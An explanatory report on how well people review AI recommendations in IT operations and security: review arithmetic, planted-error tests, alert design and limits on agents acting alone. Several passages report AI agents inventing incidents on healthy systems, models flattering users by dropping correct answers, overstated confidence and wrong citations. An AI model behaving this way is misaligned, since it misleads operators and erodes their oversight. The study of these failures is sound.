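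At work, an analyst knows her own company, can ask the recipient whether he expected the invoice, and can leave a doubtful email open, which should raise *d* and lower *f*. But Bono excluded 13 participants who scored below 40%, while a real team would include its weak reviewers. He also told his analysts how often the agent was wrong, so they expected errors. In a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The trial's 46% and 54% are therefore not obviously too low.

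### Better tools, rarer errors

The break-even ratio rises steeply as tools improve. The last column below assumes a reviewer who catches half of all wrong recommendations.

| Tool is right | *d*/*f* needed | Highest *f* at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.05% |

If a tool is right 99% of the time and an administrator overturns about half of its wrong recommendations, her review improves accuracy only if she overturns no more than about one in 200 of its right ones. Bono's analysts overturned about one right recommendation in eight. They were 3.8 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, and at that ratio a review improves accuracy only if the tool is right less than 79% of the time.

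Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the original experiment, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested this in a simulated office job. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and the attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Sawyer and Hancock point out that an automatic filter creates this condition, since every attack it blocks makes attacks rarer in the inbox.

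Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from anything else did not reliably change. In the formula, *d* and *f* therefore fall together. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the average. The effect was also stronger when participants learned after every item whether they had been right, which rarely happens in an operations centre.

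Demanding more evidence when errors are rare makes sense if only accuracy matters. The calculation here assumes that how suspicious a verdict looks to an analyst follows a bell curve, with the same width for right and wrong verdicts but a different average. The trial's rates of overturning wrong and right verdicts, 54% and 14%, then determine how well she can tell them apart. To maximise accuracy on cleared emails, she should overturn only about one verdict in 400, which would raise accuracy from 95% to 95.05%. If a missed attack were as bad as 20 false alarms, she should instead overturn 74% of the wrong verdicts and 29% of the right ones. The prevalence effect moves her towards approving everything, however harmful a missed attack would be.

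Paying reviewers for accuracy doesn't solve this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are right, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the tool improves. For example, if a careful check takes a dollar's worth of effort and the tool errs once in 100 cases, checking changes the answer in only one case in 100, so the bonus for a right answer must reach $100 per case before checking is worthwhile. The reviewer would collect that bonus in almost every case, usually for agreeing with the tool.

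A reviewer may also misjudge the tool. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who decide how much effort to spend on each project. A better AI improves the joint result if workers judge it correctly, but if they overrate it, they put in too little effort, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. This is a theoretical result, and the paper does not measure how often it happens.

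### The arithmetic of load

Suppose an analyst can spend two hours of her shift on approvals. With 60 approvals, she has two minutes for each, about what Bono's analysts used. With 240, she has 30 seconds. She could instead check 60 of the 240 for two minutes each and approve the rest unchecked. If a two-minute check catches half of the errors in the approvals she checks, she would catch an eighth of all errors.

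Better tools may not shorten an administrator's queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency that reviews applications. AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

The amount of review needed also depends on whether people can find the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second gave better signs of which answers were doubtful. At two minutes per review, that difference is more than three hours over 1,000 tasks.

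Reviewers also become less careful as requests repeat. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by default asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Hyrax reports a test in which Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the requests. Testers caught 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

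An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made automatic review the default on several plans. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it benefits when its tool runs without interruption. The comparison is also incomplete without *f*, since a classifier that blocked every command would block 100% of them too.

### What an override rate can show

Many organisations judge their reviewers by the override rate, the share of recommendations that they reject. In the formula's terms it is *pf* + (1 − *p*)*d*. One number cannot reveal three unknowns, and two very different teams can report the same rate:

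- One team's tool is right 99% of the time. Its reviewers catch 90% of the errors and overturn 0.1% of the right answers. They override 1% of recommendations, and about 0.2% of final answers are wrong.
- The other team's tool is right 90% of the time. Its reviewers reject one recommendation in 100 at random. They also override 1%, and 10.8% of final answers are wrong.

High override rates are no easier to interpret than low ones, because they can reflect mistakes as well as healthy scepticism. Bono's analysts overrode 16% of "not malicious" verdicts, and about five out of six of those overrides were mistakes.

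Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and the company suggests that review has become a habit. It concedes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the 97% is weak evidence of this without the planted-command test. It is more informative to compare that rate with how the same users respond to plans. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do disagree with the tool when considering a whole course of action.

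A sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating, as are large differences between reviewers who handle similar cases. The override rate is far more useful alongside an independent estimate of the tool's error rate. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers override only 2% of its recommendations, they caught at most two in five of its errors, even if every override was right.

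### Testing the reviewers

#### Planted errors

An organisation can measure *d* directly with a planted-error test, in which it puts known wrong recommendations into the normal queue and counts how many the reviewer rejects. In an operations centre, the software must intercept any approval of a planted error before the change reaches the live system, and planting one during a real outage would be reckless. Measuring a team's *d* to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 planted errors, which a team of five would reach in four working weeks at one per person per day.

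Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors by altering correct recommendations or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Altered recommendations are easy to produce in bulk but may not resemble the tool's natural errors. Past mistakes are natural errors, but their supply is limited. The researchers also propose a bonus for each planted error that a reviewer catches. Unlike paying for accuracy, this keeps checking worthwhile however good the tool becomes. If one case in 20 contains a planted error and catching it earns $20, a reviewer who catches them all earns an average of $1 per check, which justifies a dollar's worth of effort.

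Planted errors can sharpen reviewers' attention. Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners at once when they find one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T or O that appeared in only a tenth of the ordinary displays. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised detection of the letter planted more often from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. A team that plants only mistaken capacity diagnoses may therefore get better at spotting those but not at spotting a rollback that removes a security patch. Planting errors also makes them more common than usual, so the share of planted errors people catch probably overstates the share of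 natural errors they would catch.

#### Blind second reviews

In a blind second review, another person judges the case without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If second reviewers often object to cases the first reviewers approved, the first reviewers may be relying too much on the tool. In Bono's trial, the control group served as the blind reviewers and missed far fewer of the wrongly cleared attacks.

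Two reviewers can miss the same problem, though. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51.1% of these cells on average, and a majority vote of seven did worse than a single student. Voting amplifies the more likely answer, which for the cancerous images was the wrong one. Letting any single reviewer stop a change avoids this problem, but then any reviewer's false alarm also stops a change.

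In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues gave workers on a medical labelling platform practice images with known answers. Half of these showed cancerous cells, although only a fifth of the real images did. These workers missed fewer cancerous cells than workers whose practice images matched the real proportion.

#### Outcome audits

Natural errors show up only in an outcome audit, in which someone checks a random sample of past recommendations to see whether each was correct. The sample must include recommendations that reviewers approved and cases that the tool closed by itself. Otherwise the organisation learns only about cases that somebody already doubted. Qi and Wang cite work by De Véricourt and Gurkan showing that supervisors who check selectively may never find out whether the machine is better than they are.

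Audits are slow when errors are rare. If a tool is right 99% of the time, 1,000 audited cases contain about ten errors, which is enough to estimate *p* but too few to estimate *d* well. The correct diagnosis may also remain unclear, since a service can recover after a rollback that did not address the fault.

Checking some cases that the tool did not flag also helps protect against a tool that misses errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the American food-assistance programme. When the AI caught all the errors it could detect in principle, 21 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 met it by also doing ordinary reviews of other cases. When the AI caught 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25.

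The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, recommends several of these methods for automated decisions about people. Its *Human review* guidance tells organisations to log overrides with the reviewer's reasons, test the process on a sample of decisions, and be able to review decisions again. It also suggests "mystery shopping", a planted-error test that uses deliberately misleading information.

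### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *d* as a fixed number, but tools and people often fail on the same cases. If a faulty sensor misleads both the diagnosis tool and the engineer reading the same dashboard, *d* is close to zero for that fault, even if it was high in a planted-error test. Errors may also happen at the same time in different organisations. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that when many organisations buy the same system, they share its weaknesses. If fifty operations centres make the same mistake on one night, the resulting problem is different in kind from the one caused by the same mistakes spread over a year.

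Review can also help maintain a person's skills, a benefit the formula leaves out. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn only from the cases that the tool gets wrong and forget whenever they rely on it. If learning and forgetting are equally fast and the tool fails in 10% of cases, workers must handle 91% of cases themselves to keep their skill. At a 1% failure rate, they must handle 99%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking a right answer teaches nothing. If it teaches half as much as finding a wrong one, the 91% falls to about 65%.

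A human check may keep bad changes from being submitted at all. An engineer who knows that a colleague will read her change may test it more carefully, and an attacker who has taken over an account may not attempt a change that needs a second person's approval. A reviewer who approves everything could still have this effect, but only until people find out that she does.

Some people want a human decision for its own sake, especially when the decision affects their job or money. That preference can justify human review even when review makes decisions less accurate, but only if the reviewer actually considers the case. The ICO, for example, does not count it as meaningful involvement when a hiring manager rejects a job applicant with a click because of a low automated score.

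Finally, a reviewer can do more than accept or reject a tool's recommendation. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) compares ratings of research papers by people and by AI models. In five of six set-ups, one reviewer's ratings predicted the panel's average judgement less accurately than the AI's did, but combining the two restored performance. A reviewer with a worse record than the tool may still know something the tool does not, and a veto makes poor use of that knowledge. In the AWS demonstration, an operator who doubts both the rollback and the extra database capacity might find a solution that neither she nor the agent started with, such as switching off the feature that is overloading the database.

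## How should a tool present its advice?

An operator who reads a diagnosis and two remedies in one message has little reason to look for a third remedy. The same advice might affect her differently if it came after she had studied the graphs, or if it included the evidence against the diagnosis. Designers can change the order, content and wording of advice without making the tool more accurate. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on people outside operations centres, and some that seemed like obvious improvements had little effect.

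### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people have to think about a case before they can accept advice on it. Usually the screen asks for the person's own answer before showing the tool's. An engineer who suspects the database is at fault can then compare her theory with the tool's, and if the two differ, she has a reason to look again.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three quarters of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. The forcing designs made others choose first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table covers the cases where the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

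| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the damage. Across all questions, however, participants found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as with immediate explanations (56%), so forcing probably also made them reject some correct suggestions. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best.

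Later trials have been less favourable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half of them answered before seeing the AI's answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to zero in the last ten. In those last ten, participants who answered first got 52% right and the others 65%. The gap is only about one recording in ten and may be partly chance, but there was no sign that answering first helped.

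The participants' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, yet their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable. An engineer who has heard that a tool is nearly always right may likewise abandon a good first guess.

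*AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews defences against misleading AI advice, cites a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing designs on a task closer to approving a repair. Its 214 online participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with a planted error. Participants who first answered questions about a plan's assumptions accepted the fewest errors, but not significantly fewer than those who answered no questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the same group had the lowest accuracy. The paper recommends the questions about assumptions, but these inconsistent results do not support that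 recommendation.

Asking an engineer for her own view before showing her the tool's advice need not delay a repair. AWS's agent took four minutes to investigate a staged incident, and an engineer can record a guess in that time. Her guesses also show how accurate she is without the tool and give her some practice. The main risk is that she clings to a bad guess. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement.

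### Showing the rival explanations

A display of competing hypotheses is meant to keep administrators from anchoring on the first one. For the service that started failing at 14:05, after a release at 14:00 and a security certificate that expired at 14:04, it would list both possible causes, with the evidence for and against each. It would also suggest a check to tell them apart, such as whether another service that uses the same certificate but has no new release is failing too.

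In outline, the tool described in *JustDiag!* breaks each hypothesis into smaller claims and assigns specialised agents to test them. Each test supports the claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient to decide. The tool ranks hypotheses by the number of supporting results minus contradicting ones, a score that is not a probability. It then marks the case as resolved, provisionally resolved, needing more evidence, or stalled.

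On 66 real incidents from a large data centre, the tool's diagnoses scored 57.7, against 51.0 for the same system without this record-keeping. The average run took 457 seconds with record-keeping and 316 without it. In one incident with a surge of connections, the simpler system listed the disks as the cause and marked the case as resolved. The full system rated an overloaded application as the most likely cause, kept two alternatives open, identified the check that would decide between them, and marked the case as stalled.

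In trials on ten incidents, considering more hypotheses did not improve the tool's diagnoses. With two hypotheses, it scored 63.6 and took 449 seconds, while with four it scored 53.2 and took about 20 minutes. Removing the competition between hypotheses slightly raised the score. Ten incidents are too few to settle the matter, and a language model scored each diagnosis by comparing it with an engineer's account. The researchers did not test whether the display helps operators, so the case for it rests mainly on what is known about anchoring.

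### Explanations and the evidence behind them

Explanations alone often fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes as much work as solving the problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes the failures in earlier experiments to this. Across five studies with 731 participants, as *AI Watchdog* summarises them, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than working out the answer.

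Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as an expired certificate. An engineer might search for 20 minutes without the tool, but once it names the certificate, she can check the expiry date in ten seconds. If the tool instead attributes the incident to an interaction between three services' retry settings, she has to reconstruct the incident to check the explanation. She may instead take the explanation's length and detail as a sign of competence. Buçinca and colleagues think that people often do this rather than judge each explanation on its content.

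UXmatters' *UX Research Insights* (2025), a practitioner's article, recommends replacing a bare "Restart service X now" with a message saying that response times have doubled in three minutes, memory use is at 98%, and restarts resolved 15 similar incidents. An operator can check the two measurements on a graph. The 15 incidents are much weaker evidence because they show that restarting relieves the symptom, not that anyone found the cause.

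Links to source records make checking easier if they lead to the right records. In *TriFleetRCA*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) caused four kinds of fault in a small Kubernetes cluster and had a language model name the cause and cite its evidence. One fault was a network policy, a rule that blocked all outgoing traffic from a group of programs. When the tool searched the whole cluster, it diagnosed this fault correctly in all five trials but never cited the right evidence. It cited symptoms instead, such as an error in one of the blocked programs. An engineer who followed the citations would have inspected a healthy program and might have rejected the correct diagnosis.

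The model was small and dates from 2024, and it cited the right evidence every time for the other three faults, so we can infer little from this result about how often current tools make this mistake. But it does show why buyers should ask for citation accuracy separately from diagnostic accuracy. Software can confirm that a cited log line exists, but a person still has to judge whether the line supports the conclusion. Opening a link and reading a graph might take an administrator 15 seconds.

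### How sure is the tool?

A tool's confidence is calibrated if its diagnoses are right as often as it predicts, so that about 70 of every 100 diagnoses with 70% confidence are correct. Calibrated confidence would help an operator decide whether to accept the tool's advice. In the earlier example, where following wrong advice wasted 60 minutes and refusing right advice wasted 20, she should accept at 80% confidence and refuse at 70%. A tool that overstates its confidence by ten points can lead her to accept advice she should refuse.

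Showing a confidence percentage has not been enough to protect people. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who saw one whenever the simulated AI was uncertain did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

The confidence scores that language models give may also mean little. An early version of TriFleetRCA did not collect the field that records why Kubernetes stopped a program. When the system killed a program for using too much memory, the model reported only that the program kept crashing, with a confidence of 0.8. Patel and colleagues found that the model was equally confident with and without the decisive evidence. A team that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would miss cases like this, where the tool failed to collect the evidence it needed.

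Even a calibrated confidence figure can mislead in a particular case. Suppose a tool attributes 100 incidents to rising demand, with 85% confidence each time, and is right in 85. If the other 15 were all cache failures, the figure is accurate on average but doesn't help an engineer whose cache has just failed.

Showing the tool's record on similar cases would be more useful, for example "right in 31 of 40 diagnoses that blamed a release". The engineer can see that the sample is small, and 31 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 88%. She can read the line in two seconds, but somebody has to review the diagnoses after each incident to keep the record.

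### "No fault found" and "cannot tell"

Someone who asks a tool for the cause of an incident assumes that an incident has occurred. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested four AI agent set-ups on a demonstration shop with 24 small services. They asked each set-up three questions while nothing was wrong. Two of the four each invented an incident in two out of three answers.

OpenAI's Codex, asked for the root cause of an incident that did not exist, found connection errors in the checkout service's logs and blamed a restart that had happened 74 minutes earlier. HolmesGPT, an operations agent, tried to test a connection with a program missing from its own working directory. It took the failed test to mean that the checkout service was down and described damage to several other services. Claude Code invented nothing, but it averaged 348 seconds per question about the healthy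 system, compared with 92 seconds when there was a real fault. Dalal and colleagues explain that the raw data gave the agents no signal to stop searching.

Their company sells software that can return the answer "no active root cause". With this software, one set-up stopped inventing incidents and the other invented them in one answer out of three. The software also supplied a map of the services and their likely faults, so we cannot tell from the benchmark how much the explicit negative answer contributed. Each set-up answered only three questions, which is a very small sample.

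A tool should distinguish between finding no fault and being unable to look. When ARGUS, the Kubernetes assistant, could not read a company's image registry, the message "cannot tell, no access to the registry" would have shown the engineer where to look next. "No fault found" can also mislead, since nearly half of the analysts in Bono's study missed an attack that the agent had cleared. That message should therefore come with a list of what the tool checked and when.

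Operators need a "cannot tell" option too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In the only experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

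Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones helped only slightly. Advice made participants less likely to say "I don't know", and the effect was about as strong whether the advice appeared automatically or was available on request. Answering film trivia is very different from handling an outage, but an approval screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons removes the "I don't know" option, which these participants had and stopped using.

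### Stating the costs and the options left out

An autoscaler that recommends 10.7 GB of memory for a program could add that this setting makes sense if a shortage is about 265 times as bad as waste. The operator could then object to the ratio without disputing the forecast. Similarly, a tool that recommends a rollback could add the line "also removes yesterday's security patch". Such statements let the operator correct a judgement that would otherwise be hidden.

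A tool cannot list the options it missed. A team can address this by spending an afternoon writing its own list of standard responses, such as rolling back, adding capacity, switching off a feature, limiting a heavy client, and waiting. The tool then marks which of these it examined, and an administrator can read the list in a few seconds.

There is little research on this pattern. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people analysing data with AI could better check and steer its work when the software broke the task into editable assumptions and steps. The questions about assumptions in the writing experiment gave contradictory results. The better argument for stating costs is that an operator who does not know which costs the tool used cannot supply her own.

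### Fluent and agreeable advisers

Language models write confident prose whether or not they are right. Many researchers suspect that this fluency makes people over-rely on the models, but Sánchez found no study in his medical review that tested this directly. The closest evidence in security work comes from Malamas and Koutras's experiment, where participants accepted firm advice more readily than hedged advice. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

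Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the views of the person using it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research showing that models often abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it, even with an invalid argument. An engineer who asks "are you sure it isn't the database?" may therefore get agreement and mistake it for confirmation. Sycophancy also complicates cognitive forcing, because if she types her first guess into the chat, the model may build its diagnosis around it. She then loses the independent opinion she was supposed to compare with her own. The software should keep her guess from the model until the model has given its diagnosis.

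Models can also rely too much on other tools. Liu and Gao had 11 model configurations look for security flaws in code, using notes from an analysis program that were sometimes false. False notes that a safety check existed cut the share of real flaws found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models checked them against the code. Bono's analysts showed a similar pattern.

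Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having a model check each note against the code in a separate step raised accuracy by 12 points for one model when the notes were false, and by a smaller, uncertain amount for another. A diagnosis agent that reads "database healthy" on a status page needs the same kind of separate check.

### What developers ask of their models

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes how the model should behave. It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, to avoid flattery, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. When Claude works alone on long tasks, Anthropic asks it to be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

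OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and ranks a confident wrong answer as worse than a hedged wrong answer or no answer. It tells them not to be sycophantic and to support users in making their own decisions. When models act on a user's behalf, it tells them to limit side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

These documents state intentions, and measurements of the same companies' products are mixed. In the Causely benchmark, a Claude Sonnet model invented incidents in two of three answers when it ran inside HolmesGPT and in none of three when it ran inside Claude Code. Codex, running a small OpenAI model, invented them in two of three. Palcuie has repeatedly had to correct Claude's capacity diagnosis. Three questions per set-up is a small sample, but the difference between the two Claude results suggests that a model's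 honesty about uncertainty depends on the software around it as well as on its developer's published principles. An operations centre should test the whole product on its own healthy systems.

### The on-call alert, redesigned

Suppose a payment service starts failing at 14:05, and the usual alert reads "Root cause: release 41 is overloading the database. Roll back to version 40." The table adds the patterns above to this alert. Reading times assume four words a second, and the other times are rough guesses. Nobody has tested this alert on operators.

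| Addition | Text on the screen | Reading | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own view, before the diagnosis | "What do you suspect: release, traffic, database, other, can't tell?" | 3 s | 7 s to choose |
| Two hypotheses | "Release 41: writes per request doubled at 14:01, but errors began at 14:05. Traffic: requests rose 30%, but retries could explain that." | 6 s | – |
| Check that separates them | "Compare writes per request in the region still running version 40." | 3 s | 30 s to run |
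| Evidence link | "Graph of writes per request, 13:50 to 14:10." | 2 s | 15 s to open |
| Track record | "Release diagnoses confirmed by later review: 31 of 40." | 2 s | – |
| What the tool could not see | "Database logs not checked: no access." | 2 s | – |
| Costs and omitted options | "Rollback also removes yesterday's security patch. Not examined: switching off the new feature, limiting heavy clients." | 4 s | – |

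The additions take 74 seconds, but the engineer can spend the first ten while the tool is still investigating, so they delay her by 64 seconds after the diagnosis arrives. If following wrong advice adds an hour to an outage, the additions must prevent one such mistake in about every 56 incidents to make up for the delay. If the tool is wrong a fifth of the time, she would have to catch one more of every 11 wrong diagnoses. This assumes that the extra information does not also lead her to reject more correct advice, although forcing probably had that effect in the meal experiment.

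In a severe outage, the administrator could read the diagnosis in 19 seconds and skip the 45 seconds of checks, or do the checks while a rollback is under way. The tool should show the line about the security patch next to the approval button, because she needs it before she approves the rollback. If the rollback does not help, the errors will continue and she will notice within minutes, but a security hole reopened by the rollback may go unnoticed for weeks.

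## Which actions should a tool take alone, and which need approval?

The additions to the on-call alert take the engineer about a minute. That minute is worth spending before a rollback that would reopen a security hole, but not before restarting one crashed copy of a program, where a mistake loses a few requests. The value of a check depends on how much harm a wrong action would do and how much harm waiting would do.

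Suppose a tool's proposed action is wrong one time in five, and an engineer takes five minutes to review each proposal. Even if she catches every wrong action and never blocks a right one, she delays five incidents by five minutes each, on average, to prevent one mistake. Her review is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more harm than 25 extra minutes of outage. If the tool is wrong one time in 100, the threshold rises to 500 minutes. A needless restart does far less harm than 25 minutes of outage, while losing a customer database does far more harm than 500.

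### Sorting actions by the cost of a mistake

Whether a tool should act alone depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action, how many users a mistake would affect, how much harm waiting would do, and how good the evidence is. The table rates five common actions for a typical web service. The ratings are judgements, and a team should make its own.

| Action | Undoing it | Reach of a mistake | Cost of waiting | Evidence needed | Who decides |
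|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one pod | Kubernetes starts a new copy, but the memory contents are gone | One copy of one service | Low if other copies are healthy | A failed health check | The tool, with a cap on repeats |
| Add capacity | Easy | The budget, and any database the servers share | High at peak | Load close to the limit | The tool, up to a maximum |
| Roll back a release | Usually possible | Every user of the service | High during an outage | Errors that began with the release, and a list of what else it contained | A person, except early in a release |
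| Fail over a region | Slow and risky | Users in both regions | High if the region has really failed | Failures visible from outside the region | A person, using a rehearsed plan |
| Delete a database | Only from a backup | Everyone who needs the data | Almost none | Proof that nothing still uses it | People only |

Some of these actions are harder to undo than they look. A restart destroys evidence about the crash unless the tool first saves a copy of the memory. Extra servers open more connections to the database, which makes any existing overload worse. A rollback can fail if the old version cannot read data that the new one has written.

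Circumstances can also change an action's risk rating. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that taking a group of servers out of service is usually low-risk but can be dangerous at a region's busiest hour. Google therefore assesses each action against current conditions. A fixed prohibition suits actions that are never urgent. LeadDev, a trade publication, describes software that checks an agent's plan against rules such as never deleting a database, and stops or changes any plan that breaks one.

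### From read access to the off switch

Between the two extremes, engineers can bring an action inside the tool's action envelope by surrounding it with checks. For a rollback of the payment service from version 41 to version 40, the safeguards would come in this order:

1. The tool starts with permission to read graphs, logs and settings but to change nothing. Microsoft, for example, gives its operations agent only read access when a customer first connects it to Google's cloud.
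2. The tool gets its own identity, with permission to change the payment service and nothing else. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent with its developer's standing permissions could bring down systems worldwide after a single bad prompt.
3. Software checks the preconditions. Google's version confirms that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions already under way.
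4. A dry run shows what the command would change without changing it. The preview should also list what version 40 lacks, such as yesterday's security patch. It cannot show how the service will cope with live traffic.
5. The engineer approves or rejects the action with the preview in front of her. Google lets its agent skip this step for minor incidents, but its software restores the step when it detects unusual risk.
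6. The rollback starts with a few copies, perhaps one in 20, so that a mistake affects about 5% of requests.
7. After a set wait, software tests whether the service has recovered. Since any single sign can mislead, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, combine three: whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed, and whether all components are healthy.
8. If the test fails, software restores version 41 without waiting for anyone.
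9. An engineer can stop the tool at any point, including halfway through the rollback.

Only the fifth step needs a person during the incident. But the automatic checks catch only what someone has configured them to measure, so a rollback that reopens a security hole could pass all three recovery tests.

### A guarantee against making things worse

The fullest attempt to turn the last few safeguards into a guarantee is STRATUS, the group of cooperating agents that can undo its own changes. Its developers define the severity of a failure as

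severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service promises + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights are positive and a complete crash counts as infinite. The agent works in transactions, which are sequences of at most 20 commands. It records the state of the system, runs the sequence, and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise another agent undoes them all.

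Chen and colleagues call the resulting property transactional non-regression. Each transaction either ends with severity no higher than when it began or returns the system to its starting point, and reading data changes nothing, so severity after any number of transactions cannot exceed its initial level. In one of their examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 partway through and then lowers it to 11, so the agent keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty program image raises severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the change brings it back to 15.

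The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time, that every change can be undone exactly, and that transactions are short. STRATUS enforces the first assumption with a lock on its own agents, but autoscalers, release software and engineers also make changes in a live system. It records each change so that it can undo them in reverse order. It also rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for instance by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that a perfect undo remains difficult when an application has internal data or has contacted the outside world.

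The guarantee is also limited to the state before and after each transaction, as the other agents see it, so customers still experience what happens in between. In the faulty-image example, they would experience the severity of 30 until the undo finished. The severity formula also doesn't count every kind of harm. Leaking customer data, for example, would not raise the severity.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on simulated cloud services with deliberately introduced faults. Running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it repaired 9 of 13 faults in one test suite, AIOpsLab, while the best rival repaired six. In another, ITBench, it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), while the rival agent succeeded about 9% of the time. Restarting pods would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk, but when STRATUS did so, eight ITBench faults disappeared because the software that created them did not recognise the replacement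 pods.

The AIOpsLab tests also show how much the ability to undo failed repairs matters. STRATUS repaired two of the 13 faults when it had a single attempt, three when it could retry but not undo failed attempts, and nine when it could do both. The sample is small, but the difference supports the researchers' explanation that failed repairs leave a system harder to fix. None of these tests involved real customers. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), which maps the wider research, finds that the evidence for safety properties that allow rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

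### What the products do by default

In commercial products, the authority level is a setting. Most operators never write a policy from scratch, so the default often determines what a tool can do without approval. These are the settings of three widely used tools.

| Product | Advises or asks | Acts in part | Acts alone | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware DRS | Manual | Partially automated | Fully automated | Fully automated |
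| Kubernetes Vertical Pod Autoscaler | Off | Initial | Recreate, InPlaceOrRecreate, InPlace (experimental) | Behaves as Recreate |
| Azure SRE Agent, for incidents | Review | – | Autonomous | Autonomous |

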